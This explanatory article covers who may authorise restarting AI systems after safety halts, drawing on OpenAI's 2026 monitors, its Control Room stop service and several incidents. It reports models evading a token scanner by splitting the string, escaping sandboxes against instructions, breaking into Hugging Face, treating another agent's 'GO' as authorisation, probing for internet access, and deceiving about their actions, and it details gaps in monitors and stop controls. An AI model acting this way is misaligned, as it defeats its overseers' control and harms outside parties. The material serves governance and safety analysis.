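# Restarting an AI system after an automated safety shutdown: who may authorise it and what delay costs

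## What happens when a safety monitor stops an AI system?

A safety monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that watches what an AI system does and raises an alert when it detects a likely violation of the system's limits. Some alerts lead to a halt, which is a safety stop made either automatically by the monitor or by people acting on the alert. Restart authority is the recognised right to decide whether the system may run again after a halt. Nuclear plants, factories and trading firms have long had restart rules. At AI companies, the question of restarting became pressing in 2026, when models that work alone for hours or days began to get past the restrictions around them. Much of the published detail comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which described its monitors and stop controls in stages between July and November of that year.

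### One halted session

Suppose a user asks an agent (a model that acts through tools, such as a command line) to clear old records out of a company database. The agent runs on Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and the conversation stops partway through the job. OpenAI's help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that the monitor steps in when an agent may have misread its instructions while handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. The user compares the monitor's findings with the original request and the agent's recent changes, tool calls and outputs. If the user believes the actions were safe and followed the instructions, they can let the conversation continue where the product offers that option, but if they cannot tell, they should leave the task stopped. The monitor stays on after a restart and can pause the same conversation again.

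This halt is automatic, but a person decides whether to restart the system. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the matching guide for programmers, warns that the monitor can miss real problems and can flag legitimate activity. The review is partly meant to find false positives, which are alerts or halts with no real fault behind them. The monitor also runs asynchronously, slightly behind the agent, so the agent may have deleted the records before the halt takes effect, and the halt does not restore them. The user therefore has to check for damage as well as decide about the restart.

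A user on a phone, or under a zero-data-retention arrangement, cannot resume a halted conversation and may get no detailed explanation. In the API, the interface through which other companies' programs call the models, a stopped conversation returns an error, and OpenAI offers no general way to resume it. The guide tells programmers to send no further actions, to keep the records, to show the error to whoever is responsible for the task, and not to retry automatically. The rule against automatic retries matters because programs commonly repeat a failed request without asking anyone, and here a successful retry would amount to a restart that nobody had approved.

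An alert does not confirm that the agent stopped, so this needs checking. For some kinds of API request, the monitor only sends an alert. When an alert record marks a request as paused, OpenAI has registered a block, but the agent may still be running.

### From a detector to a page

OpenAI's own training runs and tests go through a longer chain of checks, which the company described on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). First, detectors called activation classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word or word-fragment it produces at each step. When they detect something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the actions the model took through its tools, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. The investigators look for unauthorised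 access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those who respond to pause the activity unless they can establish within half an hour that the flag is a false positive. Under the procedure as published in August, then, people ordered the halt after the monitor alerted them.

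An incident from earlier in the summer shows why the investigators read whole sequences. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes an internal model that was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never encountered the complete string. Each step could look acceptable alone. Alerts that catch this kind of behaviour take longer to check, because a reviewer also has to follow the sequence to tell whether the alert is a false positive.

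Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI put at roughly 20% of the compute used to generate the output being monitored. In August the company required the monitoring chain for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) and all evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

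### Control Room

A page gets someone's attention, but it does not stop a job. In September 2026 an OpenAI training run that had got around its internet restrictions went on for about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, amid confusion over an automatic stop that had not happened, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On 9 November the company announced a central mechanism for the stopping itself. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a service that connects every research workload that uses inference, a workload being one computing job such as a training experiment or an evaluation. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, and the Indian technology site CIOL give the sequence:

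1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. If the job uses a model as an agent, OpenAI requires an approved safety case for it: a written argument, backed by evidence, that the activity is safe enough to go ahead.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission, and produces output only if it does.
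4. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitor sends Control Room a termination request with the same identifier.
5. Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engines refuse its later requests, whichever of its models they are for.

Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after the stop order. Raj attributes the delay to a caching layer, which OpenAI uses to handle the large number of permission checks. The cache stores the result of a recent check for a short time so that the engine doesn't have to repeat it. With a stored approval, the engine can presumably keep serving a job whose permission has just ended. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

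The 35 seconds are a small part of the total wait. They are counted from when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job, and the August targets allowed half an hour for the alert and another half hour for the responders before that. Eliminating the 35 seconds would shorten the wait by about 1%. Letting the monitor send the stop order itself, as Control Room does in some cases, could save far more time, but more jobs would be halted without a person reviewing the decision first.

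Control Room cuts off the model's output but does not stop the surrounding program. As CIOL points out, the research process may keep running after it loses authorisation. OpenAI chose this design because research jobs change often and many teams write them, so a stop button inside each job would be only as reliable as that job's code, while the engines are fewer and more uniform. However, the program may still be carrying out commands the model issued earlier, so a responder who sees the output stop cannot infer that everything has stopped.

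The service is also fail-closed. If Control Room goes down, the engines cannot confirm any job's permission, so they refuse all requests until it returns. An outage can therefore halt research that has triggered no alert. When OpenAI announced the system, fail-closed mode already covered its frontier-model research, and the company expected to extend it to the remaining research workloads within days. Control Room does not cover the public ChatGPT service, but OpenAI says it has other ways to take a model offline there.

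### Who ordered the halt, and how much stopped

News reports tend to use the word "pause" for several different events. In an automatic halt, software stops the system and people review it afterwards, as with the Astra conversation above or a Control Room termination that a monitor sends. In a halt ordered by a responder, a person looks at the alert, however briefly, before anything stops. A company's management, rather than a monitor, may also decide to pause a whole class of work after an incident. OpenAI did this in July 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It paused frontier-model inference on its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it separately paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.

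A shutdown can also vary in scope, stopping one session, one workload, or all use of a model. OpenAI first paused all internal access to the long-running model in its July account, after incidents like the one with the split token. It then built a monitor that could pause a single session and alert the user, who could let the work continue if the monitor had triggered falsely. The user might know enough about the task to decide whether one session should resume, but no single user could have decided whether the model should return to use at all. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI changed the model's training, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, and replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards switched on.

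Whether a stop is automatic or decided by a person does not determine how much it affects. A Control Room outage automatically stops nearly everything, while a responder may spend half an hour deciding what to do about one job.

### Resuming, restarting under new conditions, and a fresh run

Resuming means continuing the same run or task from where it stopped. The Astra user who reads the findings and lets the agent carry on is resuming, with the same conversation, instructions and permissions.

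An AI system often restarts under changed conditions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restored a more limited path for running code and then reviewed its workloads one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes first. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and resumed it on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Whoever approves such a restart is relying on the new conditions to contain the fault, and earlier evidence about how the system behaved only partly applies.

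A fresh run replaces the halted training run with a new one. It loses the most work, because it discards all the computing already done. But a run that has gone wrong for a while may have taught the model something, and resuming from the stopping point would keep whatever it learned. If the engineers know when the trouble began, they can instead go back to a copy saved before then, which keeps the earlier training. Business Standard reported that after the September incident, OpenAI said it would not resume training that model, even though the rewards had correctly penalised the behaviour.

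It is less clear which of these a cleared job gets under Control Room. OpenAI describes orders to stop or pause a job. Raj describes only termination, with no step for making a terminated identifier valid again, so a job later found harmless may have to register again. That would at least give someone an occasion to review its safety case.

### Why stopping and restarting are different decisions

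Restarting an AI system involves more than reversing the halt once the alert clears, because the two decisions can go wrong in different ways. A person or monitor deciding whether to halt a system may stop a healthy one or fail to stop a faulty one. Whoever decides on the restart may send a faulty system back to work or keep a healthy one idle.

Even a very good monitor can halt mostly healthy sessions. Suppose that 100 out of a million sessions contain a real violation, and that the monitor catches 99 of them but also wrongly halts one in every thousand healthy sessions, or about 1,000. Only about 9% of the halted sessions would contain a violation. Someone who restarted every halted session without checking would be right about ten times in eleven, but would also restart all 99 sessions with real violations that the monitor had caught.

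The harm from a mistake also differs between halting and restarting. Suppose letting a faulty session run does 100 units of harm, holding up a healthy session for review does 1, and abandoning a healthy session does 5. Halting for review is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above about 1% (1 in 101), but restarting is better than abandoning only when the chance is below about 4.8% (5 in 105). A session with a 9% chance of a fault should therefore be halted and stay halted until a review has roughly halved that chance. The review can do this by changing what people know about the session, even if the session itself hasn't changed. These figures are made up, and the thresholds would move if less harm were at stake or the work were more valuable, but an alert good enough to justify a halt can still leave the restart undecided.

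OpenAI has not published how many jobs Control Room has stopped or how many false alerts led to a stop, as CIOL noted, and the reports by Raj and The Insider don't give either figure. OpenAI called the first version of its session monitor deliberately conservative and said in July that it was still tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. False positives were evidently common enough for engineers to spend time reducing them, but the company has not said what share of the halts they caused.

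## Which staff, committees or users may approve a restart?

An AI company can publish detailed rules for stopping a system without specifying who may restart it. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI promised to address this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, its account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face. The promise covers when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". These rules belong to the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, its internal procedure for handling such events.

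When OpenAI restarted work earlier that summer, after a server outage, the leaders handling the response did not know that an agent had been using an unauthorised message board. Another internal team had noticed this in late May, and had also noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to their test environments. The security team blocked a route the agents could use to gain extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board and were back on the internet.

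The July stop followed an outage, and OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, were not running on those evaluations. But the same problem could arise after a monitor triggers a halt. Naming an approver would not have been enough in July, because that person would also have needed to hear from the team that had seen the board in May, so it makes sense that OpenAI put escalation and restarting in the same promise.

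When OpenAI reviewed its paused workloads after the break-in, it gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure environments. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their workloads until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. OpenAI did not say in either of its August posts which person or team judges whether a run meets those requirements.

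### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has been more specific about stopping. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of receiving the page that the alert is false. The company had worded the rule slightly more strictly on 18 August, when it expected a pause unless the safety, security and research teams could determine "conclusively" that the alert was false.

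Under this rule, anyone who wants the activity to continue must show within half an hour that nothing is wrong. If the evidence is still unclear by then, the activity stops. In many workplaces, the burden of proof instead falls on the person who wants to stop a costly process.

The unclear cases could easily outnumber the clear ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company receives 100 severe alerts, and within half an hour its responders show that 30 are false and 10 are real but can't settle the other 60. If the company required proof of a fault before stopping anything, it would stop 10 activities. Under OpenAI's rule, it would stop 70. If 12 of the 60 unsettled alerts later turned out to be real, the company would have stopped 12 more faulty activities by following the rule, but also interrupted 48 healthy ones. For alerts about a critical security boundary, that trade looks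 reasonable, since a pause does little harm compared with a break-in at another company.

It also leaves 60 halted activities with no verdict, and the 30-minute rule does not cover what happens to them next. If staff could restart anything that nobody had proved faulty, all 60 could be running again within minutes, and the rule would have caused only a short delay. For the rule to achieve much, whoever wants a restart must still have to show that it is safe. Glaese's statement suggests that OpenAI treated its paused workloads this way after July, although she was talking about new requirements for whole groups of runs, not single alerts.

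When an alert pages several teams at once, the research team may be satisfied that it is false while the security team is still unsure. OpenAI's August posts do not explain whether one team can clear an alert over another's doubts. The word "conclusively" suggests that it can't, because a conclusion that the security engineers dispute is hardly conclusive. If so, any one team can in effect order the halt, and all of them must agree before the activity continues.

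The rule also depends on somebody acting. It favours a halt when there is doubt, but if nobody answers the page, or everyone assumes the job has already stopped, the activity continues, as the September training run did. OpenAI says it is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues, which would remove this weakness. Responders would then decide whether to restart an activity rather than whether to stop it, so rules on restart authority will matter more as halts become more automatic.

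### What OpenAI's committees can decide

The written powers of OpenAI's senior safety bodies mostly concern the release of models. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. Under it, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews the test results and safeguards for a planned deployment and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. Leadership can decide without the group, which in the framework's wording has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members to renewable one-year terms and picks the chair.

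The board of directors oversees them. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch report on how the committee became an independent board committee, describes the committee's power to delay a release until a model meets certain safety criteria.

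A chief executive who may accept the remaining risk of a release presumably also has the general authority to approve the restart of a training run. But the power to release a model is a poor guide to how a restart would work, because a company prepares a release over weeks, which gives its board time to step in, whereas a restarted agent can do damage within minutes that the board could not undo by reversing the decision the next day.

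The framework's rules on Critical capabilities, the level at which a model could create a severe threat of a new kind, come closest to covering restarts. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It set out no separate procedure for lifting such a halt, so presumably the usual one would apply, in which the Safety Advisory Group advises and leadership decides. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and Business Today reported on a plan that month to rewrite the framework.

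By November, OpenAI had described further reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which sets out three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements, and the Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. On a literal reading, a training run that stops and then resumes would not need this review, because the model has not advanced a stage.

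The approved safety case is the most promising of these instruments for restarts because it applies to individual jobs. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before "continuing" any frontier reinforcement learning run. That word is broad enough to include resuming a halted run, though OpenAI was still drafting the framework that would set the rules. Agent jobs under Control Room already need an approved safety case, but neither Raj nor CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* names the person who approves it or reports whether a halt suspends the approval. A halt probably should suspend it, because if a monitor stops a job for doing something its safety case ruled out, the approval rested on a mistake.

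OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, also answers this question only in part. OpenAI has response teams that investigate the root cause, scope and impact of safety incidents and act to contain them. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the company may approve a model for "continued development" and internal use, and it records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that judgement. A halt would be a natural time to review that record, but OpenAI does not say who would do so or who would then approve a restart. The framework applies mainly to released models and covers internal use only in some cases, so many experimental training runs may fall outside it.

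The table sets these arrangements side by side. "Not named" means that OpenAI's published description gives no approver. Staff may well have internal instructions.

| Situation at OpenAI | Who may stop it | Who may restart it | Is restarting mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe alert on research activity | Responders from the safety, security and research teams | Not named | Yes, in the August promise of clearer rules |
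| Job under Control Room | A researcher or a monitor | Not named | No |
| Safety incident under the governance framework | Response teams, to contain it | Not named | No, only approval of "continued development" |
| Release of a model | The chief executive or a designated person; the board may reverse the decision | Not named; the power covers releases | No |
| Agent conversation stopped by a monitor | The monitor | The user, where the product allows it | Yes |

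The user of a product is the only person the table names as able to authorise a restart, and also has the least information about how the model behaves elsewhere.

Safety policies at other companies also concentrate on stopping. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the policies of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and others in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One component it analyses is a commitment to stop deploying a model if it develops dangerous capabilities before the company has protections in place. This implies that deployment can go ahead once the protections exist, but it doesn't by itself settle who decides that they do. A commitment about deployment also doesn't give anyone the authority to restart a training run.

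### Comparing the possible holders

The owner of a run, meaning the researcher or team that started it, usually knows the most about it. The owner can tell whether a strange command is part of the task and can often clear up a false positive in minutes. The owner also stands to lose the most from a long stop, which can bias even an honest owner's decision.

In the earlier invented example, a faulty session did 100 units of harm and abandoning a healthy one wasted 5, so restarting was worthwhile only if the chance of a fault was below about 4.8%. Suppose most of the harm would fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face, and the owner bears only 10 of the 100 units but all of the loss from abandoned work. Restarting then looks worthwhile to the owner if the chance of a fault is below about 33% (5 in 15). The owner would restart a session with a 9% chance of a fault without waiting for a review.

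A separate safety team has less reason to hurry, but its incentives can be skewed too, towards keeping runs stopped. If colleagues would blame the team for an accident but hardly notice the research it held up, it might weigh all 100 units of harm but only 1 of the 5 units of lost work. It would then refuse any restart with more than about a 1% chance of a fault. If a review had reduced that chance to 3%, the team would still keep the session stopped, although it should restart once all the lost work is counted. A team independent of the run's owner therefore helps only if somebody also holds it to account for keeping runs stopped unnecessarily.

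A safety team's authority also lasts only as long as the team does. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained. Either way, a company can reorganise a team much more easily than it can change its board's duties. A company that lets a safety team approve restarts should therefore write down who takes over that authority if the team changes or disappears. Reporting lines also matter. Glaese's job title covers both research and safety, so a disagreement between a run's owner and a safety reviewer could end up with her. She might be well placed to settle it, but she would not be independent of either side.

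The responder who ordered the halt is a good choice for clearing obvious false positives, because they are already awake, have the logs open, and may have spent half an hour on the alert. For anything harder, the responder has had little time to investigate and may be biased by wanting to justify the halt or be done with the alert. It seems sensible to let many people stop a run and far fewer restart it, since a needless stop usually does less harm than a needless restart. A responder should be able to halt a job alone, but this should not give them the right to restart it alone.

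Requiring two people to approve a restart reduces the risk that one person's haste or self-interest decides the matter. If each reviewer would wrongly approve 20% of faulty runs and they judge independently, both will approve only 4% of them. But reviewers rarely judge independently. If both read the same summary, prepared by the run's owner, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could be close to 20% again. Requiring two approvals also blocks more healthy runs. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of them, and they judge independently, about 19% will fail to get both approvals.

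Two approvers work better when they know different things. The run's owner could explain what it was supposed to be doing, and a safety or security reviewer could check whether the fault might affect other systems. In July, one team knew about the message board while another was repairing the server. Requiring approval from both teams might have brought that information together, but approval from two researchers on the same project probably would not have.

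A board committee is furthest from the daily pressure to ship. OpenAI (2026) said in July that it was examining the Hugging Face incident with outside advisers and with oversight from its board's Safety and Security Committee, but overseeing a review is a weaker role than approving a restart. Some critics also want OpenAI's nonprofit to answer for restarts. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that the commitments state Attorneys General secured from OpenAI cover how quickly the company resumed training and evaluation after a partial fix. The group reads safety and security as the one area where full nonprofit control survived the company's restructuring. The argument is reasonable for a decision of that size, which affected many runs and put outsiders at risk, but much less so when a monitor has stopped a single evaluation. Directors cannot be on call for every job, and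 they would end up relying on staff summaries.

Who may approve a restart should depend mostly on how far the damage could spread if the decision were wrong. A responder and the run's owner could together approve restarting a single job after a clear false positive. If the shutdown was justified, or nobody can tell, a reviewer from outside the project should have to agree. After an incident like July's, senior leadership should decide whether to restart a whole class of work, and a board committee should be able to object before the restart takes effect. This would be slower than leaving every decision to the owner, but most halts would never reach the upper levels, so the extra delay would fall on the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

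The system must be able to recognise a genuine approval, whoever has the authority to give it. According to OpenAI, during the July break-in one agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" on the shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, though nobody at OpenAI had approved anything. The company has since been training its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. That should help, but a rule that only certain people may approve a restart is safer if the approval goes through a channel the agents can't write to. Control Room comes close to this, since a job's permission does not depend on what the model believes.

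### When the user holds the authority

For agents in everyday use, the user often decides alone whether to restart, because only the user knows what the task was meant to do. A monitor may detect that an agent is deleting 4,000 database records but not whether the user wanted them deleted, and the company's safety staff would have to ask the user.

The same user sees very little beyond that one conversation. If a fault in the model causes similar deletions for 500 other people, each of them may think it is a one-off and let the agent continue. Only the company can see the pattern. Users can therefore judge whether they asked for a particular action, but they are poorly placed to judge whether the model often does the same thing. A company that leaves individual restarts to users still needs its own staff to review the halts together and to withdraw the option to resume when too many point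 to the same fault.

Users also approve actions other than restarts. Some agents ask permission before running a command or changing a file, for example, and a person who supervises an agent all day may answer dozens of these prompts. The approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully users check these requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are unsafe. A careful user refuses all 20, along with 10 harmless ones by mistake, and so approves 97%. A careless user who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but lets through about 19 of the 20 unsafe ones. To tell these two users apart, a company would have to run a controlled test that includes requests it knows to be unsafe, and count how many of them users refuse.

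A user who has learned that "yes" is nearly always the right answer to ordinary prompts may click it out of habit after a halt, when it does more harm because a problem is more likely. In this invented example 2% of ordinary requests were unsafe, while in the earlier one about 9% of the halted sessions contained a real violation, a rate more than four times as high. A restart request should therefore probably look different from a permission prompt. It should show what the monitor found and ask the user to confirm specific facts, such as whether the agent deleted the right records.

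Repeated halts call for more caution than the first one. Suppose a halted session has a 9% chance of containing a real violation, and the monitor stops it again after the user lets it continue. If the monitor catches 99% of faulty sessions, and its false positives are rare and unrelated to each other, the chance of a real violation rises to about 99%. But false positives are often related. A legitimate job that deletes old records, for example, will resemble a destructive one every time the monitor checks it. If a healthy session of this kind has an even chance of triggering a second halt, the chance of a real violation rises only to about 16%. The user may know whether the task is likely to cause repeated false positives. But the user may also have been wrong to approve the first restart, so after a second or third halt it is worth asking someone who did not approve the earlier one.

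Often nobody is watching when a monitor halts an agent, because people leave agents to work overnight or build them into programs that run on a schedule. There may be no one to ask until morning. The safe default is for the agent to stay stopped until a person answers, in line with the rule against automatic retries in OpenAI's guide for programmers. This can leave the agent idle for some hours, and a business that can't accept the delay can put a person on call, as OpenAI does for its own research.

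At work, the user may not be entitled to accept the risk either. An employee can run an agent on another department's database of customer records. The employee knows what they asked the agent to do, but the other department would have to deal with the consequences of a wrong deletion. An employer could let employees restart agents that work only on their own files, and require the data owner's approval when an agent can change anything shared.

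## What must be shown before a halted system runs again?

Anyone who approves a restart needs evidence that the system is fit to run. In 2026 AI companies had no agreed standard for that evidence, but OpenAI resumed paused work three times between early summer and October and described some of its checks each time. Anthropic reported a partial restart of its own in August. People rather than monitors ordered all of these pauses, although in September an automatic stop should have come first but failed. The cases therefore mostly show how a company reviews a halt that it chose. A fully automatic halt might get a quicker and narrower review.

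### Restoring access to a long-running model

OpenAI's long-running internal model, which had split a token to get past a scanner, also broke out of a sandbox meant to isolate it from other systems. It was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had been told to post its results only to Slack. The contest's rules ask entrants to post publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records built on it.

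OpenAI spent much of the review that followed the pause in internal access turning such failures into adversarial evaluations, which try to provoke bad behaviour. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better, after finding that its models tended to lose track of them in long sessions. In the replays of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

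Some of the misses are less reassuring than that label suggests. In one, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and nothing happened only because the command timed out. In another, it logged in to some of its user's other machines without a good reason and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees. Neither incident did much harm, but whoever approves a restart also needs to know what the same action would do if it succeeded.

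OpenAI acknowledged that its replays are limited because a model doesn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour. Suppose engineers run 100 replays and the model misbehaves again in 20 of them. Only those 20 replays test whether the monitor catches misbehaviour. Even if it catches all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14% (at the usual 95% confidence level). OpenAI described its own set of replays as small and did not give a number.

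OpenAI concluded that it could restore limited access, but did not say who made that decision or how long the pause had lasted. By 20 July the model had been back for several weeks, and the company had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. That record covers only this model's monitored sessions. In the same weeks, agents in OpenAI's unmonitored cybersecurity evaluations were getting onto the internet and, after the restart in early July, into Hugging Face.

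### One workload at a time after Hugging Face

When restarting after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI examined the environment around each workload more closely. According to its August account, the break-in came from evaluations in which models with reduced safeguards exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name.

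While OpenAI reviewed its paused workloads, it was introducing a standard that required stronger isolation around any workload that runs model-written code and around software that a model's output might compromise. Network controls had to prevent a single compromised workload or service from opening a path to the internet or to other internal networks. The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing privileges and began using its own models to attack the new boundaries. On 18 August, OpenAI still had a significant number of workloads on hold because they did not yet meet the standard.

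Checking each workload separately takes time, but it suits this kind of fault. A model may be safe to run in one environment and unsafe in another, depending on what it can reach, and a single verdict on the model would miss that. Based on its own testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the break-in, but they were not in use where the agents were working. A reviewer should therefore check that the safeguards are switched on for each workload and that they work.

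OpenAI paused RL training in general for two weeks but held back its largest planned RL run for longer. During that hold, which it announced publicly on 18 August, it used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, validate the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the large run's restart to 28 August, after the company had set new safety and security requirements for the training environment. OpenAI did not say who approved either restart. It called the large run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear whether engineers continued training already under way.

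OpenAI restarted the large run while still holding back some smaller experimental runs, even though the smaller runs put less at stake. This order suggests that the company was judging whether each environment was ready, and it may simply have put more engineers on the environment that mattered most to it.

The most specific evidence of alignment from those weeks concerns Astra. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the break-in and built "honeypot" tests around them, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. The older model Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests, which the post doesn't give. Zero attempts in 300 tests would suggest a true rate below about 1%, while zero in 20 would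 leave the same upper limit of 14% as before. OpenAI also published these results to support Astra's release, whereas the restarted run was training future versions. Further training can change a model's behaviour, so the tests need repeating during the run even if the model scores well at the start.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August, during a summer when every major AI lab had disclosed cyber incidents, Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk RL environments (the simulated settings in which models train) for several weeks. By then, the company had resumed part of this work. If "several" means three or more, the pause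 may already have been under way when Anthropic said it did not need one. A partial restart like this one and OpenAI's lets lower-risk work resume without waiting for the hardest cases.

### The run that would not stop

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. Its environment was supposed to keep it off the internet, but it reached an outside service and got an answer. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the model then sent 18 more questions. Most passed on clues about the author, but in four the model was looking for a way to browse the web or a second way out of its environment.

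Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives clock times from OpenAI's incident report. The outside answer arrived at 9:50, the monitor raised its highest alert at 10:02, and a reviewer saw the alert at 10:05. An automatic stop should have ended the run but failed, and OpenAI acknowledged that this caused confusion about whether anyone needed to stop it. Staff stopped the run by hand at 12:34. Under the rule OpenAI had published in August, the responders had until about 10:32 to show that the alert was false or pause the run, so they missed the deadline by about two hours.

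OpenAI considered the event much less serious than its earlier ones. Dalmacija Danas' *OpenAI zaustavio rad na najnaprednijim AI modelima* explains that the company still gave the event weight because it had sharply tightened its controls only a month before. Training had resumed in August on the condition that those controls were in place, and one of them had a flaw. This is a good reason for a wide pause, because a run that gets past a shared control casts doubt on every other run that relies on it.

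OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and gave two accounts of what would end the pause. In the incident report, it promised to confirm that the fault was gone and to complete further targeted tests, according to Dalmacija Danas. A spokesperson told Axios that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards and alignment improvements, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. An outsider with access to the repair and the test results could check whether OpenAI had kept the promise in the report, but the spokesperson's condition depends on OpenAI's own confidence.

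OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune. Some wire reports, including NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, date the escape to 2 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that the incident report gives 20 September, the only one of the two dates consistent with an 11-day pause.

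### Why the model did not go back into training

OpenAI left the model that had escaped out of the October return and said it would not put it back into training. It planned a fresh run with added alignment measures and tests, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. This seems puzzling at first, because the company had also said that the rewards correctly penalised the model's actions, and penalties in RL are meant to make the penalised behaviour rarer.

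News accounts of the incident report do not give OpenAI's full reasoning, but the facts they give make a fresh run sensible. Engineers cannot tell from a penalty for one escape what the model has learned from its other attempts. OpenAI found more cases in which agents had reached outside services through the same fault, and its monitoring had underrated the severity of some of them. Suppose a model gets outside help 50 times in training. The grading system penalises 40 of these attempts but rewards the other 10 because the answers were right and nothing looked wrong. Training then reinforces whatever separates the 10 from the 40, which might be skill at avoiding detection. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reported such a pattern in the September run, but a company that has just discovered gaps in its records of a run cannot easily rule it out.

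OpenAI had also recently taught agents to cheat and to pass messages among themselves without intending to, according to Tom's Hardware's account of the company's technical report on Hugging Face. Going back to an earlier saved copy might not have helped in September, because the engineers had found additional cases that the monitors had underrated and might well have had no copy they could confidently call clean. A fresh run also lets them apply the new alignment measures from the first step.

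A new RL run can reuse earlier training, since RL comes after the much longer stage in which a model learns from text. OpenAI, for example, cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra that same month. In tests, the model had been deceptive about its actions and had continued with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to start further RL runs from the same base model, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by the AI commentator thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

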